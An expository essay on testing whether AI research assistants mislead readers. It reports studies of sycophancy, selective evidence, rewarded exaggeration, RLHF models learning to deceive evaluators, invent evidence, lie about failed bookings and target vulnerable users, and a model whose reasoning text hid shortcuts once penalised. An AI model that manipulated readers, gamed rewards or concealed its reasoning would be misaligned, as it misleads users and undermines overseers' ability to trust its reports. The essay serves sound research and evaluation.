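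Michael Klenk's definition is probably the most awkward for developers. Klenk thinks manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons. An acceptance reward has this fault because it scores agreement the same whether or not the message gave good reasons for it.

Two of these ideas make a workable test for a research assistant. Influence is manipulation if it works regardless of whether the claim is true, or if it would stop working once the researcher knew about it. Reporting only the two positive runs does badly on this test, because a researcher who learns how the assistant chose them should lower their confidence from 0.87 to 0.62.

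### Evidence that only confirms

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and tells a chatbot their current hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and gives examples of how the world is, so the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples of how the world would look if the hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes them for ordinary evidence.

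Suppose 100 researchers each give the claim about pathway A a probability of 0.3. Thirty of them tell the chatbot that they think the claim is true, and 70 that they think it is false. The chatbot then gives each one a test result drawn from the test's usual probabilities, as if what they said were true. A positive result goes to 24 of the 30 and 14 of the 70. These 38 researchers raise their probability to 0.63, and the 62 with negative results lower theirs to 0.10. The average across all 100 is still 0.30, whether or not the claim is true.

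The general proof works the same way. Write h for a hypothesis, d₀ for the user's original evidence and d₁ for the chatbot's example. By Bayes' rule, the user's new belief in h is

p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / sum over all hypotheses h′ of p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator is the probability the user assigned to the example. It is also the probability that a sycophantic chatbot produces that example, if users state each hypothesis with probability equal to their belief in it. When Batista and Griffiths average over all the examples the chatbot might give, these two probabilities cancel and leave p(h | d₀), the user's initial belief.

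Individual users fare worse than the average suggests. After many examples, the 30 researchers will be almost certain that the claim is true and the 70 almost certain that it is false. Real test results would have led all 100 to the same answer. The exact balance depends on the assumption about how often people state each hypothesis. If all 100 said the claim was false because they thought that more likely, one example each would lower their average belief in it from 0.30 to 0.20, even if the claim were true.

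Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of Wason's number task in which the rule was that all three numbers are even. Everyone started with the sequence 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1-Chat gave them a new sequence.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
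|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, where the AI had instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule.

Several of these differences were not statistically significant. The confirming group did not find the rule significantly less often than the contradicting group, though Batista and Griffiths had predicted that it would. The confirming and default groups did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Equivalence tests suggested only that any difference between those two groups was smaller than about 12 percentage points in discovery and 11 points in confidence. The default group did find the rule less often than the contradicting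 group, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test.

The fivefold gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is much clearer, although this comparison was exploratory. More people dropped out of the random group (16.1% gave no final confidence rating) than the confirming group (1.8%), but even if all of them had failed, about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule. The planned comparison of confidence between the confirming and contradicting groups was also clear. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that confirming examples keep people confident than that they prevent discovery more than contradicting examples do.

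Random sequences probably helped more than contradicting ones because they ruled out more guesses. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 2, 8, 14 can switch to "even numbers in increasing order". A random sequence may rule out both guesses. An assistant that always argues against its reader still lets the reader's view determine which evidence it presents.

The default chatbot's behavior also differs from the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha defended. A chemist's hypothesis can fail when they test a compound it picks out, but an example made to fit the hypothesis can't count against it. Such an example provides no evidence, and a chemist who knew how the chatbot chose it would ignore it, so presenting it is manipulation under the two-part test. The task was short and abstract, so the effect on a working scientist could be larger or smaller. An acceptance reward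 would encourage the chatbot to present such examples, while an accuracy reward would discourage it.

### Evidence that is true but selected

An assistant can also exploit a reader who knows exactly how it selects evidence. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a theory by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Suppose a researcher gives each of 100 claims a probability of 0.3 and will run an expensive experiment on any claim whose probability reaches 0.5. The assistant knows which claims are true, but its reward depends only on how many experiments the researcher runs. It openly commits to a test that always flags true claims and flags three in seven of the false ones.

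The test flags all 30 true claims and 30 of the 70 false ones. Half of the flagged claims are true, so the researcher gives each a probability of 0.5 and runs 60 experiments. A full report would have led to 30 experiments. With no report, the researcher would have run none, because a probability of 0.3 is too low to justify an experiment.

No test could do better for the assistant. A Bayesian's possible posteriors must average to the prior, and here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The share of claims that reach the threshold therefore can't exceed the prior divided by the threshold, which is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If the researcher required a probability of 0.9, that maximum would fall to 33%.

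The researcher gains nothing from this advice. At a threshold of 0.5, the loss from a failed experiment equals the gain from a successful one, so the 30 successes and 30 failures cancel out. The full report would have given the researcher the 30 successes without the failures.

Language models can learn this kind of strategy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, reinforcement learning taught a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade about as well as much larger models. The improvement carried over to simulated readers it had not trained against. The theory assumes that the reader knows the persuader's policy. Researchers rarely know what policy an assistant learned in training, so they could do worse than the theory predicts. If the researcher in the example thought that the test never flagged false claims, they would be certain of all 60.

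The definitions disagree about this case. The influence is open, the researcher reasons perfectly, and the advice leaves them no worse off than silence would. The advice also passes the two-part test, because the assistant flags true claims more often than false ones and the researcher already knows the policy. But avoiding manipulation is not enough to make the advice faithful, because the assistant knew which of the flagged claims were false and did not tell the researcher.

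An accuracy reward would solve most of this problem. The expected log score per claim is 0 for the full report, −0.42 for the test and −0.61 for silence, so the assistant would learn to report everything. The exception is an assistant that has grounds it can't put into words.

### Exaggeration that helps

An accuracy reward can also encourage exaggeration. The cautious researcher, for example, would reach 0.63 only if the assistant reported one positive run as two. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds and reads a result with a likelihood ratio of 9, which should raise their probability to 0.9. If they use only half of the log evidence, roughly the weight that the psychologists in McDiarmid's study gave to disappointing replications, the ratio counts as 3 and they end at 0.75. If the assistant reports a ratio of 81 instead, it counts as 9 and they end at 0.9, so the assistant's expected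 log score is higher when it exaggerates.

| Assistant reports | Researcher ends at | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (true) | 0.75 | −0.40 |
| 81 (false) | 0.90 | −0.33 |

The false report gets a higher accuracy reward. The exaggeration does not come from a misunderstanding about the drug, and a more accurate belief model would only make the exaggeration more precise.

The false number can do damage later. A colleague who reads the same report and weighs evidence correctly will end at 0.99. The researcher may enter 81 into a statistical analysis or quote it in a paper. If the researcher discovers that the assistant squares its ratios, they will take the square root of 81 before applying their usual discount, and end at 0.75 again. The assistant would then have to report 6,561 to bring the researcher back to 0.9.

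The exaggeration leaves the researcher with the right belief about the claim but a false one about the evidence. A definition of manipulation based on harm might excuse this, but the assistant hides the exaggeration, and it would stop working if the researcher knew about it. Many well-meaning parents and doctors do something similar.

One remedy is to check every statement against the record and penalize false ones. This would stop the assistant from reporting 81, but the assistant could still lead readers to that ratio by omitting evidence. Suppose the ratio of 9 comes from three results that each multiply the odds by 9 and two that each divide them by 9. If the assistant omits one of the two unfavorable results, the rest multiply the odds by 81, and every statement in the report is still true. Developers would therefore have to audit what the assistant omits as well as what it writes.

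Training with a simulated reader who follows Bayes' rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but leave the real reader at 0.75. Developers could instead use simulated readers who know how the assistant chooses its messages. These readers would correct for exaggeration, so the assistant would no longer benefit from it. But real readers would need to understand and use the same information to make that correction, and labeling messages as AI-written had little effect in the experiment on policy arguments. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests a more specific warning, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation, by measuring whether it changes how far users' beliefs shift.

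The most practical remedy may be to limit what the belief model can influence. Another part of the system would first decide what the report says, including every relevant result and stating its strength accurately. The belief model would then help choose the wording and examples, and help decide whether to work through the calculation. With this approach, reports would be longer, someone would have to decide which results are relevant, and the order of the results would still affect some readers.

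### Answering as the reader would

A belief model could also distort the assistant's answers to direct questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI forecasts what a camera will show after each plan it considers, and people choose a plan whose forecast looks good. But some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so everything still looks fine. The AI must have modeled the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, so the developers train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is actually happening.

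The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. They disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when the developers need the truth. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

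After seeing all five runs of the drug test, a research assistant that acts as a direct translator would answer 0.10. One that acts as a human simulator might answer 0.87, because a researcher who had found only the two positive runs would conclude that. Training on well-understood drugs would not distinguish the two kinds of assistant if researchers already had the right answers.

A belief model is a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues worried that training might produce one by accident, but a developer who builds a belief model into an assistant provides one deliberately. The Alignment Research Center, the organization behind the work, later held a competition for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since a human simulator has less information to draw on. The counterexample is a human simulator that picks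 at random among the situations a person would consider possible, using the AI's internal state as its source of randomness. The counterexample works when simulating a person is easier than translating the AI's knowledge, which is more likely if the assistant already contains a simulator.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training could plausibly produce an honest reporter, but they wanted a method that couldn't fail in this way. A sensible precaution is to keep the belief model out of the part of the assistant that answers factual questions, as Bengio and colleagues do with their Predictor.

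### Rewards that the assistant can influence

An acceptance reward depends on a person the assistant can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he rates the first experience at −100. But that experience turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. After three experiences, the system's total reward is +100.

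Bob's original self would object to this, and his later self would object to stopping. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose standards should count and found problems with all of them. The table applies their results to a researcher.

| Standards used for the reward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The researcher's at each moment | The assistant gains by making the researcher easier to please |
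| The researcher's at the end | Any persuasion pays if the researcher finally approves |
| The researcher's at the start | The assistant preserves the researcher's old mistakes |
| Those the researcher would have developed without the assistant | The assistant has no reason to help the researcher develop better ones |
| The researcher's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The assistant may be unable to do anything useful |
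| The researcher's, for the current reply only | The assistant may learn to write something like clickbait |
| One set that the developers consider correct | The developers may choose badly |
| All those the researcher might come to have | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

An accuracy reward belongs in the second-to-last row, but unlike with most rewards of that kind, the assistant can't increase it by changing anyone's standards of truth. Whether the drug acts through pathway A doesn't depend on what the researcher or the developers think. If the developers use people's later opinions as the right answers, however, the assistant could increase its reward by changing those standards.

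An accuracy reward also doesn't determine which questions are worth asking. An assistant rewarded for a researcher's satisfaction with their progress could steer them toward easier questions, which the researcher might come to prefer. In their 2025 conference tutorial *Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Gordon and colleagues were still asking whose preferences to follow when people's preferences change.

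### What training on approval has produced

Two experiments in 2024 showed that training on approval can produce misleading behavior that nobody intended. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on rewards designed to resemble human approval. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People who could see the passage then had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right.

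Training made people approve the model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after one version of the training, people's acceptance of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model cherry-picked evidence, invented some, and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. In a programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, which is roughly how people had been checking programs. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and sometimes wrong, but still passed the evaluators' tests. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on deliberately planted flaws did no better than chance on the trained model's flaws.

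A research assistant's readers may also be short of time and unable to check everything, so this experiment is quite close to their situation. Longer time limits would probably have reduced the effect.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The models learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other users appropriate advice.

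Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this targeting. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good.

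Williams and colleagues simulated these users and acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, but the targeting result is still a serious warning for anyone building a belief model. Ordinary training on paid raters offers some protection against targeting because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. An assistant that models each researcher individually loses that protection.

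Later studies have mostly examined finished chatbots. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025), in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use the system again, so developers who train on such ratings would reward sycophancy. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found that models gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* builds on other recent findings that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations.

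These studies show that the problem persists beyond the small models of 2024, but they don't establish its cause. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on approval may contribute. A chatbot may also treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or simply continue along the lines of the user's text. Training one version of a model with an acceptance reward and another with an accuracy reward, then testing both on the number task, would help separate these explanations.

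### Teachers model their pupils too

An assistant can still take its reader's beliefs into account. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of math exercises. It is designed to influence pupils' beliefs and would be useless if it didn't. People can also consent to such influence, as they do when they ask for a lesson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and failing to offer advice that someone needs as the opposite vice.

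An assistant with no model of its reader can accidentally mislead people with true statements, just as someone who mentions recent plane crashes to a nervous traveler can leave a false impression of how dangerous flying is. The researchers who badly underrated two successes in four experiments had seen only correct numbers. An assistant that could predict their mistake would know to explain that two of the four experiments would rarely succeed if there were no effect.

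No assistant can avoid influencing its readers. A surgeon describing an operation has to give a 90% survival rate, a 10% death rate, or both in some order, and patients are more likely to agree if they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing the more persuasive version can still be manipulation, though some people conclude it can't be, because some influence is unavoidable. In its example, a man on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

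The assistant still has to choose some wording and order, and it is better to choose them with the reader's likely mistakes in mind. Teachers can usually explain such choices to their students. A biology teacher can tell a student, "I'm showing you this diagram because you think blood gets its oxygen in the heart," and the lesson works just as well. A research assistant could similarly say in its advice which belief it assumed the researcher held and why it chose each result. The researcher could then correct the assumption or ask for the results the assistant left out.

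## Testing whether an assistant's advice is faithful

Someone has to approve or reject an assistant before researchers rely on it. This reviewer might start by having a language model search the assistant's messages for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The search is easy to run, but the reviewer will learn little from it about how far readers' beliefs will move.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* found that four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion were poor at predicting how far a conversation moved people's beliefs. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either harmful (encouraging unnecessary spending) or helpful (encouraging sensible spending).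 All but one of the methods' scores had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

Self-reported beliefs are noisy, which weakens any correlation with them. But language models' forecasts of each person's final belief were compared with the same noisy reports and reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, partly because the models were given each person's starting belief. The forecasts were still off by 14 to 17 points on average, so they could help a reviewer choose which conversations to examine but couldn't replace asking people what they believe.

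*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a much larger project with 10,101 participants, found something similar. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a public policy. It used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when given a hidden goal but told not to deceive anyone. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. With investment advice, however, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs more often. Searching for tactics is still worthwhile, since manipulation is objectionable even when it fails, but the reviewer also has to measure beliefs.

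### Test 1: True and false claims

The first test measures whether the assistant moves people toward the truth. Researchers rate how likely each claim in a set is to be true, read the assistant's advice, and rate each claim again. Only the testers should know which claims are true, so the claims could come from unpublished replications, for example. About half the claims should be false.

Suppose researchers' average belief in both true and false claims starts at 50%. Assistant A raises their belief in true claims by 20 points and lowers their belief in false ones by 15. Assistant B also raises their belief in true claims by 20 points, but it raises their belief in false ones by 18.

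| | Before | After assistant A | After assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in true claims | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Average belief in false claims | 50% | 35% | 68% |
| Gap between them | 0 points | 35 points | 2 points |
| Brier score if everyone is at the average (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Assistant B fails because it persuades readers almost equally well of true and false claims, and leaves them less accurate than they started. The two assistants would score the same on a test that used only true claims. A developer who measured agreement would prefer B, which raises belief by 19 points on average, compared with 2.5 for A. The result also depends on the share of claims that are true. If it were 90%, B's Brier score would be 0.13, a large improvement on 0.25, because raising every belief would usually help.

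The test also needs a comparison group that reads the same evidence as a plain list. Akbulut and colleagues compared their assistants with a set of information cards. In their study of health supplements, the assistant that was not told to manipulate people was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. If readers of a plain list also end with a gap of 35 points, assistant A has added nothing.

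Like an accuracy reward, this test can favor one-sided evidence for a true conclusion. A faithful assistant will also sometimes make people more confident in a false claim, because the available evidence supports it. The reviewer therefore needs dozens of claims and a way to find out what the assistant concluded from the evidence.

### Test 2: The assistant's confidence and the reader's

The second test compares the assistant's confidence in a claim with its readers' confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for exam and trivia questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using models that are now old. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, then asked people who had read only the model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. In a hypothetical example they give, the model's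 confidence is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95.

Across experiments with 301 people, readers usually overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Their estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy when the explanation's opening words matched the model's confidence, for example by expressing doubt when the model was unsure. An assistant that fails this test may therefore need only better wording.

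A research assistant may reach its conclusions over days of work, so the reviewer needs a running record of its confidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a system that keeps one, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An AI agent doing materials research registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a written reason. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and it can't edit or delete earlier entries. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. A similar agent without the protocol spent 83% of its steps running tests and never updated an explicit probability, so it left no record of its confidence to compare with readers' beliefs.

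In one example, the probability of a hypothesis falls from 0.35 to 0.16 after the agent attaches evidence against it, which divides the odds by about 2.8. A researcher who started at 0.5 and gave the evidence the same strength would end at 0.26, so a reader can disagree with the record without having been misled. A cautious reader who gave the evidence half its weight would end at 0.37. To allow for such caution, testers can give a second group the recorded evidence without the assistant's message. If that group ends at 0.37 on average and people who read the message end at 0.6, the message is misleading people.

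The record may be unreliable because the agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies most of its own evidence. Across three research tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have judged those hypotheses well, or may not have tested them severely enough. A reviewer can use the known answers from the first test to check whether about 80% of the claims recorded at 0.8 are true. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor of the evidence, but they haven't built one. Their agent also worked without human readers, so comparing its record with readers' beliefs remains a proposal.

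### Judging the assistant's explanations

The reasons in such a record may reassure a reviewer if they sound sensible. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to an ordinary reader. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, which is a narrower idea than faithful advice. It is expert-like, or "expert-aligned", if it relies on the features that specialists would use. For example, a model might correctly predict that a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and truthfully explain that it relied on the patient's demeanor. That explanation is faithful but not expert-like, because doctors give more weight to age and temperature.

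T-FIX measures how expert-like an explanation is. Specialists first agree on a list of criteria for a task, such as being over 65 for sepsis. A language model then splits each explanation into claims and gives each claim 1 if it fully matches the criteria, 0.5 if it partially matches and 0 if it doesn't match. The explanation's score is the average across its claims. An explanation with one full match, one partial match and two claims that don't match would score 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

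Across six models and seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology, most correlations between these scores and the models' accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. An expert-like explanation is therefore little evidence that the answer is right, though it may be what convinces an expert. The scoring also needs more checking, because each task had few specialists and the detailed validation covered only 35 examples.

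It is harder to test whether an explanation is faithful. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help someone predict how a model will answer new questions, as faithful ones should. It compared several kinds of explanation, including the model's own written reasons, and on average none helped more than no explanation. The models were small and from 2023, so newer models may do better.

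A reviewer can also test whether the assistant's explanation is faithful by changing the evidence. If the assistant attributes its low confidence in pathway A to the three negative runs, the reviewer can remove those runs and ask again. If the assistant's recorded probability for pathway A hardly rises, something else probably caused its low confidence.

### Test 3: Telling researchers how the assistant chose

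The third test measures whether a belief survives once the reader knows how the assistant selected its material. Researchers rate a claim after reading the advice. They rate it again after testers explain how the assistant chose what to include, and a third time after reading everything it left out. For the five runs of the drug test, ideal Bayesian readers would give these ratings:

| What the researcher has read | Assistant shows two positive runs | Assistant shows all five runs |
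|---|---|---|
| The advice | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| The advice and how the assistant chose the runs | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Everything the assistant had | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The falls in the middle column count as a failure. Real readers' beliefs will change less than this, so testers should look for a clear fall across many claims.

Testers have to infer how the assistant selects evidence by comparing what it found with what it reported. They might learn, for instance, that it reports 90% of the results that favor its conclusion and 40% of the rest. They can't rely on the assistant's own account of its selection policy, and the developers may not know the policy because training produced it.

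Mentioning selection could itself make people suspicious. A comparison group should therefore receive an equally detailed explanation of an assistant that reports everything. If that group's confidence falls just as much, the explanation is causing general distrust. Readers may also ignore the explanation, as they largely ignored labels saying that an AI wrote a message. Testers should check that readers understood it.

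Akbulut and colleagues included such a check, a compulsory quiz after they told participants about the study's deceptions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* also ended with a full explanation of the hidden goals. But both projects collected their final belief ratings before these disclosures. One more rating afterwards would have shown how much of the change remained, with almost no extra effort.

The second rating can miss an assistant that openly follows a policy designed to win agreement, like the one that flagged false claims along with true ones. The third rating would catch this, because the assistant knew which claims were false. No rating can show the effect of knowledge that the assistant can't put into words.

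### Test 4: After a delay and on new problems

A researcher may raise a rating out of politeness or because the advice is fresh in their mind. The fourth test therefore repeats the ratings several weeks later and adds new problems with known answers, much like a test of model integration. Researchers will have read other things in the meantime, so a control group that never saw the advice should answer the same questions.

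False beliefs can last as long as true ones, so the reviewer should again compare the two. Suppose that after a month assistant A's readers average 64% on true claims and 40% on false ones. The gap has shrunk from 35 points to 24, but the advice is still useful. An assistant would fail if its readers' gains on true claims faded while their false beliefs persisted.

Another failure appears only after a delay. An assistant might correctly give a claim a probability of 60% because only two small studies support it. Readers might also rate it at 60% that day, but at 80% a month later, when they remember the conclusion and have forgotten how weak the studies were. Psychologists call a similar pattern the sleeper effect.

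People's ratings may also differ from what they do. In the study of health supplements, Akbulut and colleagues let participants give up part of their payment for a trial of the product. The assistants affected people's stated preferences but had no significant effect on this choice. Testers could give researchers a small real budget to divide among follow-up experiments. A researcher who rates pathway A as 10% likely but spends most of the money on experiments that make sense only if A is right has probably not absorbed the advice.

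This test is slow, and the people who return may differ from those who drop out.

### Test 5: Real experts

Testers can run the first three tests on simulated readers in an afternoon to find obvious faults. But a simulated reader can favor the wrong assistant. In PersuasionTrace, bare repetition easily swayed an ordinary language model playing the reader. Simulated conversations can also be unrealistic. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in them than in real ones. Mills and colleagues found that GPT-4's results as a reader broadly agreed with people's but sometimes differed, so they recommend using automated readers alongside people.

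Members of the public aren't a good substitute either. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew little about the exam questions and had to rely on the explanation. An expert may notice a weak argument that those participants would accept, or trust an explanation because it uses the right technical terms. Results also may not carry over from one group of people to another. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or US showed significant differences. So an assistant that has passed a test with chemists still needs to be tested with economists before economists use it.

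The test doesn't need hundreds of experts. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, shifts in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If experts vary as much, 40 of them rating ten claims each would give 200 shifts on true claims and 200 on false ones. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of

22 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.2 points

This is easily enough to distinguish assistant A, with a difference of 35 points, from assistant B, with a difference of 2. The true error would be somewhat larger, because ratings by the same expert or of the same claim tend to be similar.

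An assistant fails if it did well with simulated readers but changes experts' beliefs as much on false claims as on true ones. If experts' beliefs hardly change on either, the assistant isn't misleading them, but there is little reason to approve it. Experts who know they are in a test may read more carefully than they would on a busy day, so testers should set realistic time limits. They should also leave out claims that an expert already knows to be true or false.

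### When a test becomes a reward

If developers train an assistant to pass these tests, passing may no longer be good evidence that its advice is faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem that Google discovered by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Google had intended to leave this text alone because it can reveal when a model is cheating.

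Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of this small run, which did not contribute to any released model, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but its use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions track the number of shortcuts taken, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459.

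The model's wording stayed about the same in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the change in wording, though the evidence is only one pair of runs.

The second test is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the assistant's evidence supports a probability of 0.2, but its message leaves readers at 0.8. A developer who rewards agreement between the assistant's recorded probability and the readers' probability wants the assistant to change its message, but it could earn the same reward by recording 0.8. Rewarding a high T-FIX score could teach it to mention the right medical criteria without using them. Rewarding beliefs that readers keep after testers describe how the assistant selected its evidence could teach it to select evidence in ways that sound harmless.

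The first test holds up better because the assistant can't change which claims are true. A developer can train on an accuracy reward, as long as the reviewer tests the assistant on different claims. The reviewer still needs the other tests, and the developer should keep them out of training.

Repeated attempts can also undermine the tests. Suppose each version of an unfaithful assistant has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer submits 20 versions. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The reviewer should ask how many versions the developer has tried, test each one on new claims, and tell the developer which test a version failed without revealing the claims.

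## What AI-assisted discovery shows about researchers' understanding

Researchers have already learned from AI systems, and these cases are a rough check on how AI advice affects the people who receive it. Researchers may come to believe something true or false, and they may understand it or take it on trust. With AlphaFold, for example, biologists gained justified confidence in many predicted protein structures without learning why the proteins fold that way.

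### Teaching grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn an idea from an AI system and then use it themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

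AlphaZero has no words for its ideas, so the researchers searched its internal calculations. Its network turns each position into thousands of numbers (16,384 in one of the layers they studied). They treated a concept as a list of weights, one for each number, that gives every position a score. When AlphaZero looks ahead, it prefers one line of play to others. If a concept lies behind that preference, the score should be at least as high in the chosen line as in a rejected one, at every step t:

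v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the numbers for the positions in the chosen and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a position had only three numbers: 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the chosen line, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 in the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so whatever the first number tracks is a candidate concept. Many lists of weights can meet this condition, and the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which gives most of the numbers a weight of 0.

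Schut and colleagues looked for concepts only in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the better one to score about 61% against the other, so AlphaZero probably learned the concepts late in its training.

Most candidates were still useless, and two filters removed them. The teachability filter used as its pupil an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. Schut and colleagues trained the pupil on some of those positions, tested it on new ones, and compared its progress with that of a pupil trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

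The filter for novelty measured how accurately each list of weights could be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this value was positive no matter how many patterns the researchers used. The filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. But this filter compares concepts with human games, and grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

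Like a simulated reader, the pupil helps decide what is worth teaching before a grandmaster spends time on it. Schut and colleagues tested it on new problems, not on whether it agreed with the lesson. It may still poorly predict what people can learn, because it went through its examples dozens of times.

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but no explanation in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

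| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

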